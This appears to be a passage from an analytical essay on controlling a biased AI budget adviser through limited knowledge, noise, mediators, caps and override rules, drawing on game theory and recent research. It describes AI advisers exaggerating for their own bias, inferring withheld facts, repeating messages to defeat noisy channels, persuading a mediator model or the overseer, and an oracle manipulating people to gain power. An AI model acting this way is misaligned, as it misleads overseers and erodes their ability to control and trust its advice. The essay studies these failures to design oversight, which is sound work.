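Language models don't yet behave like the expert in the theory. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, had eight models play the expert in the uniform-quadratic model. They told each one its bias and payoff, and collected nearly 40,000 messages. At a bias of 0.12 the best equilibrium has two intervals, so a strategic expert would convey little more than "low" or "high". The language models instead tended to report the state plus the bias. A decision-maker who knows the bias can subtract it to learn the state, so the exaggeration gained the models nothing. Telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

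This is only the first step in the breakdown of full honesty. The models played single rounds, so they could not learn that a reader would correct for their bias. Some could probably go beyond this step. When the researchers revealed how many intervals the equilibrium had, models trained to reason before answering named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages. The other models did so in at most 0.5%.

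*The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) finds that when the two sides have different goals, reinforcement learning never produces a stable language, although it can give them higher payoffs than the best equilibrium. A system that keeps learning from the director's decisions might therefore change how it communicates.

As long as the system only adds its bias, the director does best to subtract it. She could estimate the bias from earlier projects where she knows what the work really needed. Suppose the bias varies evenly between 0.05 and 0.2 from case to case and she always subtracts the average, 0.125. Her loss is then about 0.0019, or a typical error of £43,000, which is lower than with any of the four levers at a bias of 0.1.

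The adviser may also have a bias that the director has no reason to suspect. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises earlier findings that further training on a narrow subject, such as insecure computer code or risky financial advice, can make a model behave badly in many unrelated areas. A preference for large budgets could likewise come from training unrelated to budgets.

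If the adviser is unbiased, an overseer's precautions only make her decisions worse. Showing it only five groups raises her expected loss by 0.0033, while a cap of 0.9 raises it by only 0.0003. An overseer who doubts that the adviser is biased therefore risks much less with the cap.

### Removing knowledge in training

The system learned in training what a new roof usually costs, but it gets the builders' quotes only from the file. The director controls the file, but only the developer controls the training, so a council that wants an adviser with gaps in its general knowledge has to find a developer who will make one.

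Developers can limit what a model knows fairly well by filtering its training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had removed documents related to biological weapons. Their stricter filter dropped any document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, removing 8% of the main training text and 9% of the text for the final stage. The filtered models scored at chance on questions about the subject when they had to rate each possible answer separately, and their general abilities didn't suffer. They also resisted relearning the subject during 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about it. Models that had learned the subject and then been treated to suppress it lost their resistance after less than a tenth as much training.

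Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered single tokens instead of whole documents to produce a model that knew biology but not medicine. They worked at this level because models learn even from short fragments of text. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English documents.

They measured the effect of filtering by how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At 1.8 billion parameters, their largest size, an unfiltered model would need about a thirtieth of the computing power to match the document-filtered model and a 7,000th to match the token-filtered one. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging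 because commercial models are far larger.

In the theory, though, the director wants an adviser that knows only which fifth of the range the state is in. A filter that removes most of what a model would have learned about building costs instead leaves it with poor estimates that can still take any value. Such an adviser resembles the expert with an unreliable source, whose advice gets worse because his bias grows relative to what he knows.

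A filter is also unlikely to remove the bias itself, because a preference for large budgets is a general tendency. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text.

Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which they call unlearning, but this works much less well. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) covers six methods, three models and three sets of tests. Either much of the knowledge remained, and emphasising the keywords in a question brought it back, or the model's general abilities collapsed. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts from the scores a model gives to possible next words, without further training.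 According to *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026), removal may also work for one wording of a question but fail for another with the same meaning.

Building costs would be especially hard to unlearn. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) describes the problem as worst for facts densely connected to other facts, and the price of a roof is connected to wages, materials and the prices of thousands of other roofs.

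These studies show what a persistent questioner can get out of a model, which may be more than the model uses when it writes an ordinary report. But an overseer who wrongly believes that unlearning has worked can lose more than if she had let the adviser set the budget. This happens at b = 0.1 with five groups, where her loss is 0.0113 if the adviser secretly knows the state.

An overseer could tell the system to ignore what it knows. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, told nine models to answer several hundred forecasting questions using only knowledge from before January 2023. The models' training had already covered the outcomes of some of the questions. If the instruction had worked, the models would have forecast those events no better than events that happened after their training. The instruction closed only 48% of the performance gap between the two groups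 of events.

Models trained to reason at length kept a larger advantage than the others, even though 99% of their written reasoning contained no forbidden reference. Human forecasters did about equally well on both sets of questions, so the advantage did not come from easier questions. None of these models had a stake in the forecasts, whereas a biased adviser would have a motive to use what it knows as well as the ability.

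### Facts the adviser can work out

A model may be able to infer a fact even after filtering removes it from the training text. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements of the distance between a city labelled only "City 50337" and various known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. Afterwards, the model could identify the city as Paris, name its country and say what people eat there more often than guessing would explain. It did so without seeing the statements again or writing out any reasoning.

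The ability was unreliable, especially in the smaller model and for complicated patterns. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that compared them, and today's models are much stronger than either. If the director leaves the builders' quotes out of the file, a model with the school's floor area and the usual price per square metre can make a good guess at them.

Even a rough guess can do harm. Suppose the bias is 0.1 and the system is supposed to know only which of five equal groups contains the state. If it can also work out which half of the group the state is in, it names the next group up whenever the state is in the upper half. It would do the same if it knew the state precisely, so the director's loss is again 0.0113 and the whole benefit of coarsening is lost.

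With five groups, any hint better than a coin toss is enough to make the system exaggerate, because the group averages are exactly 2b apart and the system is already indifferent between honesty and naming the next group up. Fewer groups leave a margin before it exaggerates. With four, neighbouring averages are 0.25 apart, and the system exaggerates only if it estimates that the state is more than 0.025 above its group's average. States in the upper half of a group are on average 0.0625 above the group's average, so a hint that is right with probability q moves the system's estimate by 0.0625(2q − 1), which exceeds 0.025 when q is above 0.7. The same calculation for other numbers of groups gives the following limits.

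| Equal groups | Loss if the adviser is honest | How accurate the hint can be before honesty fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0033 | 50%, no better than chance |
| 4 | 0.0052 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.0093 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.0208 | 100% |

With three groups, the loss is higher than the director's loss under a cap, 0.0087, and a cap works however much the system knows. At this bias, coarsening is better only if she is confident that the system can't correctly guess the upper or lower half more than 70% of the time.

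### Withholding the details of a case

Unlike a manager who can't forget ten years of running a site, an AI system can start each case with no memory of the last one, so it lacks any information the director leaves out of the file unless it can infer it or look it up. *Nothing to See Here* (2026) mentions a design along these lines, AirGapAgent, which gives a system only the data its task requires.

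Filtered training would make this more effective. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions on the missing subject and found that their filtered models answered well when given the relevant passage. This is a weakness if the aim is to keep dangerous knowledge from users, but it would help the director, because a system with no prior knowledge of building costs would know only what she put in the file about them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement in which a company gives the model access to specialised databases only when it is working for trusted users. The system must not have web search, because it could then look up what the director left out.

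Removing a fact from a file can take more than deleting a line, because a reader may still infer it from the remaining text. Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) tested how well language models can remove sensitive information from 514 documents in *RedacBench*. They listed 8,053 statements that a reader could infer from the original texts and checked which could still be inferred after redaction. More advanced models removed more of the sensitive information but still had trouble preserving the rest.

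A model that prepares the file may also reveal what it leaves out. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked them to write a story. The word never appeared, but a second model choosing between two possibilities could identify the secret up to 79% of the time from the story's topics and images. A budget summary differs from a story, but a hint that accurate would defeat four groups and leave three intact. *Nothing to See Here* covers a cruder failure, in which the model that removes something describes the removal in the finished document.

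The director needs an adviser because the right budget depends on many details that somebody has to weigh. With so many details, blurring each one doesn't blur the total very much.

Suppose θ is the average of ten cost figures, each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and the system learns only whether each figure is in the upper or lower half of its range. Although the system knows little about each figure, its estimate of θ can take eleven values only 0.05 apart. With a bias of 0.1, it would report them honestly only if they were at least 0.2 apart. Hiding some of the figures altogether wouldn't help, because each one it did see would still move its estimate by 0.05.

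### Restricting what the adviser can say

The director has far more control over the system's output. Every report passes through software that can reject, shorten or delete it before she sees it, and none of this requires knowing how the system works.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) worry that a very capable "oracle", an AI system that can only answer questions, might use its answers to manipulate people into giving it more power. One of their two designs lets the system choose only from a fixed list of answers that its owners believe are safe. To allow general answers, the owners can instead estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and accept only shorter ones.

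The limit has to cover everything the system sends about a question. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the owners trust messages of up to 5 bits but want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. If they get half of the answer from each of two oracles and can't check the first half before asking for the second, the oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message.

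A menu of five budgets does no more against bias than asking for a grade from one to five, because the system still knows the exact state. A menu is still useful because it leaves little room for anything the director didn't ask for. In Holtzman and West's tests, for example, short jokes gave no information about the secret word, because the models told the same few stock jokes whatever the word was.

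A fixed format also prevents misreading. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found that their software had scored GPT-5.5 as if it distinguished only two groups of states. In 80% of its messages at that bias, the model had stated the seven equilibrium intervals correctly to six decimal places, but the software had put interval numbers and interval boundaries on the same scale.

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, the owners occasionally hide an answer from everybody. An automatic process later compares the hidden answer with what happened and rewards the system for accuracy. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the system gets no reward. The system therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer, and it gains nothing by influencing its readers.

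In one experiment, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies, and publishing a forecast affected the profit. As intended, the network learned to predict what profits would be without the influence of a forecast, so its error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

In the uniform-quadratic model, the chance of a lost message changes what the decision-maker concludes from silence. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design also loses some messages, but it works by changing what the system stands to gain. To use it, the council could hide one report in twenty, set the budget without it and reward the system only for how close its hidden estimate came to an independent audit of what the work needed. If this removed the bias completely, the only loss would come from the hidden cases. It would be 0.0833 ÷ 20, or 0.0042, compared with 0.0300 for the best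 noisy channel at a bias of 0.1.

That is a large improvement, but it depends on training the system with this reward, and a bias from earlier training might remain. The council would also have to avoid asking a second system the same question whenever it hid a report, since the first system might then base its estimate on the effects of the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) contains a variant in which the erasures happen only in the world model the system uses for planning, so no real answers are lost.

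### Why noise must fall on the whole report

An overseer who wants a noisy channel might think of deleting or changing words at random. The system can defeat this by repeating itself. Suppose the channel turns "high" into "low", or the reverse, 10% of the time. If the system writes the word three times and the director goes by the majority, she is misled only when at least two copies are wrong. The probability of this is

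3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8%. With five copies it is 0.9%.

Repetition works even better when words disappear, because one surviving copy is enough. At a bias of 0.25, the best channel drops one message in ten, and the overseer's loss is 0.0625. If the system sends its message three times and each copy is dropped independently, all three disappear only one time in a thousand. Silence then nearly always means that the system chose to say nothing, and the overseer's loss rises to 0.0783, not far below the 0.0833 for no advice at all. A system that has seen a high state benefits if its message arrives, so it has a reason to repeat it. Ordinary prose is also repetitive, so a five-page report with every tenth word missing still makes the recommended sum clear.

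AI systems can learn to do this without instruction. Vital, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, trained pairs of neural networks on a guessing game. One network described an image in ten symbols, and the other had to pick the image out of 1,024. Some pairs trained with half of the symbols blanked out at random. The sender received feedback on whether the guess was right, but not on which symbols were missing. In tests with half of the symbols missing, these pairs were right 82% of the time, compared with 11% for pairs trained without noise. With no symbols missing, both groups were right 99% of the time. The two networks in a pair shared a goal, which a biased adviser and its overseer don't, but a sender can use the same method whenever getting its message through serves its own goal.

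The noise therefore has to apply to the whole report, so that one random draw decides whether all of it arrives or none of it. Losing reports is easier than replacing them with random text. If the system writes freely, the director will notice that a random text is not about the school, and noise she can recognise doesn't change how she reads the other reports. Replacement works only if the system chooses its report from a menu, where any entry could be genuine.

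At a bias of 0.1, the system could file one of two standard forms or nothing, and the software would lose one form in 126. The director would approve £180,000 or £660,000 depending on the form, and £100,000 if she received nothing. A programmer could set this up in an afternoon, but it would reduce her typical error only from £176,000 to £173,000. It would also fail if the system could reach her any other way, such as through a note in the project file or a comment to a colleague.

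## Whether an overseer can keep to a noise level, a mediator or a decision rule

Noise, mediation and binding rules all require the finance director to resist something that will look sensible at the time, such as repeating a question that got no answer, looking up what a mediator heard, or cutting a budget she agreed to let the system set. The software that loses one report in 126, for example, also has to stop her from asking for another copy. If the system's knowledge is limited instead, she has nothing like this to resist once the advice arrives, because the action she then wants is the one the system expects.

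### Asking again

If a channel loses each report independently with probability ε, the chance that it loses k reports in a row is εᵏ. At a bias of 0.25, where noise helps most, the best channel loses one report in ten. The system files a report only if the school needs more than £167,000, and the director approves £250,000 if no report arrives.

A third of these silences are lost reports. If she could find out which ones, her typical error after a silence would fall from £276,000 to £144,000, so she has a strong reason to ask again. But if she always asks again, silence becomes better evidence of a low state and she approves less, so the system stays silent less often.

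| Requests per decision | Chance of losing every report | System stays silent below | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | £167,000 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 1% | £64,000 | 0.0704 |
| 3 | 0.1% | £22,000 | 0.0783 |
| 4 | 0.01% | £7,000 | 0.0816 |

With more requests, the loss approaches 0.0833, the loss under plain talk at this bias. The arithmetic is the same as when the system sends several copies of its report, but here the director overcomes the noise herself. At a bias of 0.1, a single repeat is enough to bring the loss back to 0.0308, because the chance of losing both reports is 1 in 15,876.

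A human adviser would notice being asked the same question twice, but an AI system can start each conversation afresh, with no record of the first time. The director could therefore repeat a question secretly, and doing so once would only help her. Repeating questions does harm when the system adapts to her habit, for instance because its developer trains it on records of how the council used earlier reports.

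Software can remove the temptation to ask again by making one random draw for each decision. It combines the case number with a secret key to produce a number that looks random, and discards the report if that number falls in the lowest tenth of its range. The same case number always gives the same result, so asking again doesn't recover a lost report. The draw has to depend on the decision rather than the wording of the question, or the director could get new draws by asking about the roof and the windows separately. The same draw also has to apply to every AI system that can read the file.

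The director must not have the key or see a delivery log, because with either she could tell which silences were due to lost reports. The adviser could know the key without harm, because it already chooses its report as if the report were certain to arrive.

### Keeping the original report hidden

A mediator has to conceal more. At a bias of 0.3, the best mediator recommends either £300,000 or £567,000, and recommends the lower amount after 7 in 52 high reports. Nearly half of the £300,000 recommendations (47%) therefore follow a high report. The director would like to know which ones, but if she could find out, the adviser would stop reporting low states.

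The overseer can get the adviser's original report without going through the mediator. The software that runs the adviser may save its output in a log that she can open. She could also give the same file to a fresh copy of the adviser and ask it directly, which a decision-maker with a human expert can't do. So she must have no direct access to the adviser on any case that goes through the mediator. An auditor can open the originals once the money is spent, because the overseer can no longer revise the decision by then.

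The garbling needs only a small program with two possible inputs, two possible outputs and one random draw. An auditor can read it, or feed it 1,000 high reports and check that about 135 come out low. The director also needs to know that the approved program is the one that runs.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, describe hardware that can show this, called a trusted execution environment. It is a part of a processor whose contents can't be read or changed by software outside it. To check what is running there, the director sends a random number. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program, combines it with her number and signs the result with a key that the hardware protects. She then checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program. Because she sends a new number each time, no one can replay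 an old answer.

The council's own staff could then run the mediator without being able to look inside it. Everyone would still have to trust the processor's manufacturer. Duddu and He's security assumptions also exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing.

An outside body, such as an audit office, could do the same job by holding the key and the sealed reports. A legal duty of confidentiality might restrain its staff better than a promise restrains the director. But the staff could read the reports, and the director could telephone them. Casella and colleagues' human mediators did badly without a binding rule, so an outside body should run the fixed program rather than use its own judgement.

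### Language models as mediators

A program of this kind can't read a five-page report. If the adviser writes freely, something has to turn the report into "high" or "low", and a second language model is the obvious candidate.

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* that capable models could act as trusted third parties in tasks currently infeasible with cryptography. Their proposal restricts the model's inputs and outputs, controls where information can flow, and gives the model no memory. The lack of memory would suit a mediator, since nobody could ask it afterwards what the adviser had written.

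Duddu and He built a system along these lines and found that sealed hardware isn't enough, because a model can reveal its private inputs in its answers. They trained their model to resist attempts to make it repeat sensitive text, and added a monitor that rewords any answer that still reveals sensitive information. They report negligible leakage and a drop of less than six percentage points in performance on other tasks.

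The secrets in their applications are details such as a person's occupation or address. A mediator instead has to hide whether the original report was high, which a slightly more confident tone in its recommendation could reveal. The recommendation should therefore be one of two fixed sums, with no accompanying text. Letting the small program do the random garbling is also safer, since the model then only classifies the report.

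Most language models that researchers call mediators do a different job. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), human sellers argued over a purchase with a buyer played by an AI system. In one condition, a small version of GPT-5 watched the conversation and decided when to step in, and the full version wrote the message. In another, a crowd worker mediated. The model's instructions were to be neutral and to guide the two sides to a voluntary agreement. The two sides talked to each other directly, so the mediator had no report to hide.

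*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) studies private conversations that prepare people for a negotiation. People reported roughly similar gains in trust and confidence with the automated mediator and with human mediators. The automated mediator inferred their preferences more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95 for the human mediators. This suggests that a language model can do the listening part of mediation. However, the automated mediator also writes a summary of the conversation for a human supervisor, and a director who read it would learn what the mediator was meant to garble.

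### When the mediator sides with the adviser

A second model may have the same bias as the first. If officials who liked generous budgets rated both models' answers during training, both may have learned to favour high sums. A model from a different developer is less likely to share the bias than another copy of the adviser, but a product with a different name may still have it.

A shared bias can help the director at first. Suppose the bias is 0.3 and the second model, which is meant to garble the reports, shares it and so never turns a high report into a low one. The director still believes that low recommendations may come from high reports, so she approves £300,000 after each low recommendation. Her loss is 0.0617 instead of 0.07, the same as if she had bound herself to the two sums.

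If she reviews past cases and finds that every low recommendation meant a low need, she will approve only about £67,000 after the next low recommendation. The adviser then has no reason to report low needs, and her loss rises to 0.0833. If nobody tells her about the pattern, the arrangement could work for years and then collapse when an audit reveals it.

A much stronger bias in the second model itself, above 0.367, does harm from the start. The model then always recommends the higher sum, £567,000, even when the adviser reports a low state. A director who follows that advice has a loss of 0.0878, slightly more than if she had no advice.

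The adviser might also persuade the second model to side with it, even if the second model doesn't share its bias. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) describes this danger in repeated negotiations among several language models. One strategic participant can influence agents that would otherwise cooperate, steer the final agreement, or form a coalition against another party. In the paper's framework, one party secretly prefers that no agreement is reached, and each agent keeps a trust score for every other agent from one game to the next. The paper measures how much agreement an agent loses by not making the best use of that trust.

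These are negotiations rather than mediated advice, so they can't be used to estimate how often a mediating model would side with an adviser. They do show why letting the mediator read the adviser's prose is risky. If the adviser has to choose from a menu, the council can use the small program instead of a second model, which removes the risk of the adviser persuading the mediator.

### Caps on what a system may decide

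Under the best binding rule for a bias of 0.1, the council lets the system set any budget up to £900,000. This limit is easy to enforce because the payment software rejects larger sums, but the director's promise to let smaller budgets stand is harder to enforce.

Many organisations would send larger requests to a person instead of cutting them off at the limit. In this example, referring them to her makes no difference if she learns nothing more, because £900,000 is already her best decision in those cases. If she sends a surveyor who finds the exact need, the system passes cases to her only when the need is above £900,000. Her loss then falls slightly, from 0.0087 to 0.0083, not counting the surveyor's fee.

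Some evidence suggests that language models respond well to a published rule that makes decisions for them. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games where each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if they cooperate. In one game, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. When nothing was added to the games, the models consistently chose the selfish action.

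In one version, a player could delegate its decision to a mediator whose full plan was public. The mediator could, for example, cooperate for both players if both delegate, and act selfishly for a player who delegates alone. A player whose partner delegates then gets a payoff of 2 by also delegating and at most 1 by acting for itself. Tewolde and colleagues found that such mediators and contracts for payments between players were the most effective of the four arrangements they tested. The models' justifications for their choices often referred to their own payoffs.

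This mediator carries out a decision and can't be overruled, so it is closer to a binding rule than to the mediator who only recommends. The result shows that models can follow the incentives in a published rule, but the games contain no private information, so it doesn't show that models would report a budget honestly.

### Tightening a cap and overruling a choice

Suppose the director learns that the bias is 0.12 and lowers the cap from £900,000 to £880,000 before the system reads the next file. The system can still choose its preferred budget up to the new cap, so she has broken no promise. The software should record when she changes the cap, so that she can't lower it after seeing a budget and claim she did so earlier. She should also avoid lowering the cap in response to high sums, since a system that learns over many cases might distort its current choices to keep the cap from falling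 in later ones.

Overruling a choice after seeing it has a different effect. Take a system that may choose any budget, and suppose that in a random share r of cases the director works out the true need from its choice and approves that instead. Let c be the amount by which the system overshoots the need. On average the budget then exceeds the need by (1 − r)c. The system wants this average to equal its bias b, so it sets

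c = b/(1 − r).

The director's squared error is c² when she leaves the choice alone and zero when she overrules it, so her loss is

(1 − r)c² = b²/(1 − r).

At b = 0.1, the overseer's loss is 0.0100 if she never overrules the system, 0.0111 if she overrules it in 10% of cases, and 0.0200 if she overrules it in half. At two thirds, her loss is 0.0300, about the same as with plain talk. Each override improves that day's decision, but the habit raises her overall loss because the system's requests are higher in all the other cases.

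The opposite happens if she overrules the system using her own evidence. Suppose a surveyor finds the true need in a randomly chosen 10% of cases and she approves that sum. The system's choice has no effect in those cases, so it has no reason to change its behaviour in the rest, and her loss falls to 0.0090. She can also correct an obvious mistake, such as an extra zero, without harming its incentives. But she has to avoid using the system's own choice to work out how much to cut from it.

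### The duty to allow overrides

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to stop it, and to decide "in any particular situation" not to use it or to disregard, override or reverse its output.

Deciding not to use the system is compatible with a binding rule if the person decides before seeing the advice. The power to reverse an output goes further, because it applies after the system has chosen. Software that made every choice within the cap irreversible would therefore seem to conflict with the provision, although the text requires these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate".

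The EU's AI Act doesn't govern a British council's building budget. Examples of high-risk uses on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include job-application sorting software and credit scoring that could deny someone a loan. A European bank might let a system approve loans up to €5,000, but its staff would need to be able to reverse individual approvals and refusals.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, sets the following dates:

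| High-risk systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by EU safety law and their safety components (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

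A bank can't avoid the duties by putting a second model between the adviser and its staff. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026, regulators would treat several linked AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. Human involvement would not take a system out of the high-risk category either. The guidelines could still change before the Commission adopts them.

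Mediation raises another legal question, because Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to interpret the system's output correctly. They could hardly do so if they didn't know that a program had garbled it. Publishing the garbling rule, which the theory requires anyway, would help, but Article 14 does not specify whether an overseer must be able to see the original report.

The law requires that people have the power to overrule the system, but not that they use it whenever they disagree. An organisation could ask for a written reason for each override, accept only reasons that don't rely on the system's choice, and publish how often its staff overrule the system. This is weaker than a technical lock and more like a promise that a decision-maker keeps to protect her reputation, but a new manager may not feel bound by it.

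Ruling out some actions in advance, as Kolotilin and colleagues propose, may fit the duty better. If the council allowed only five widely spaced budgets, the director could overrule the system by choosing any other sum on the list, but she would not want to. At a bias of 0.1, her loss would be 0.0113, compared with 0.0087 under the cap, a fairly small increase in return for keeping the power to reverse the decision.

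### Advice that persuades

The theory assumes that the decision-maker interprets each message correctly and that its wording doesn't otherwise affect her. But a long report from a capable AI system might change her mind because it is written persuasively.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how persuasive AI systems are. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

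| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. They then had another eight hours of coaching, in which they could see what the AI system would have written in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

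In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

The systems seem to have an advantage because they write more. An unrestricted system averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held a system to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

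Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader was making things up. Participants who already knew more about the issue were not much better protected. AI's lead over the human persuaders was 5.4 points among those participants and 7.0 among those who knew less.

The experiments don't show how far a finance director would change a budget. The participants were online volunteers with little at stake, and the researchers had told the systems to persuade them. AI's effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, and the effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. But the council has to decide within weeks, so it can't wait for the effect to wear off.

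If persuasive writing makes the director add even £30,000 to every budget, it raises her loss by 0.03², or 0.0009. That is slightly more than she gains from the best noisy channel or mediator at a bias of 0.1.

Limiting what the system knows does not protect against this, because a poorly informed system can still write a long report full of claims. A channel that loses one report in 126 still delivers the arguments in the other 125. Noise helps only if the system must use standard forms, and in that case the forms, rather than the noise, keep the arguments out.

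A mediator that passes on only a number also removes the system's prose, provided the mediator is a program that the prose can't influence. A binding rule works even if the director reads every word, because no argument can raise the budget above the cap. But the system could still persuade her to raise the cap for the next case or overrule it in this one, so someone who hasn't read its reports should set the cap. For high-risk uses, the law requires that overrides be allowed, so the system could still persuade her to overrule the cap.

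A word limit is the simplest precaution, even though it has no benefit in the uniform-quadratic model, which contains no persuasion. In the experiments, shorter and slower messages reduced the system's effect by about 4 points. The limit should cover the whole exchange about a decision, or the system can spread its claims over many short messages.

The model also leaves out a drawback of short reports. The expert in the uniform-quadratic model can't prove anything, but a real adviser can attach a builder's quote or show its calculation. A director who receives only a number can't check such evidence. She could have a member of staff verify the documents separately and give her the results without the system's commentary.

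### What each lever requires

The table sets out what the director would have to do to use each lever with an AI adviser.

| Lever | What she must control | What she must promise | What she must know about the bias | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting the adviser's knowledge | Everything it can learn, look up or infer about the case | Nothing after the advice arrives | A safe upper limit, because a slight underestimate can multiply the loss | The adviser works out more than she intended and exaggerates without her noticing |
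| Noise | Every route by which a report can reach her, including other AI systems | To accept one random draw per decision and not ask again | A reasonable estimate, though mistakes cost little because the gain is small | Repeated requests or extra copies bring back plain talk |
| Mediator | Access to the original reports, and the program that garbles them | Not to look at the originals or question the adviser directly | A reasonable estimate, as with noise | Someone reveals the originals, or the mediator stops garbling and she finds out |
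| Binding decision rule | The sums that the payment software will accept | Not to use the adviser's choice as a reason to cut it | A rough estimate, because a slightly wrong cap is still almost ideal | Frequent overrides lead the adviser to ask for more, or it persuades her to raise the cap |
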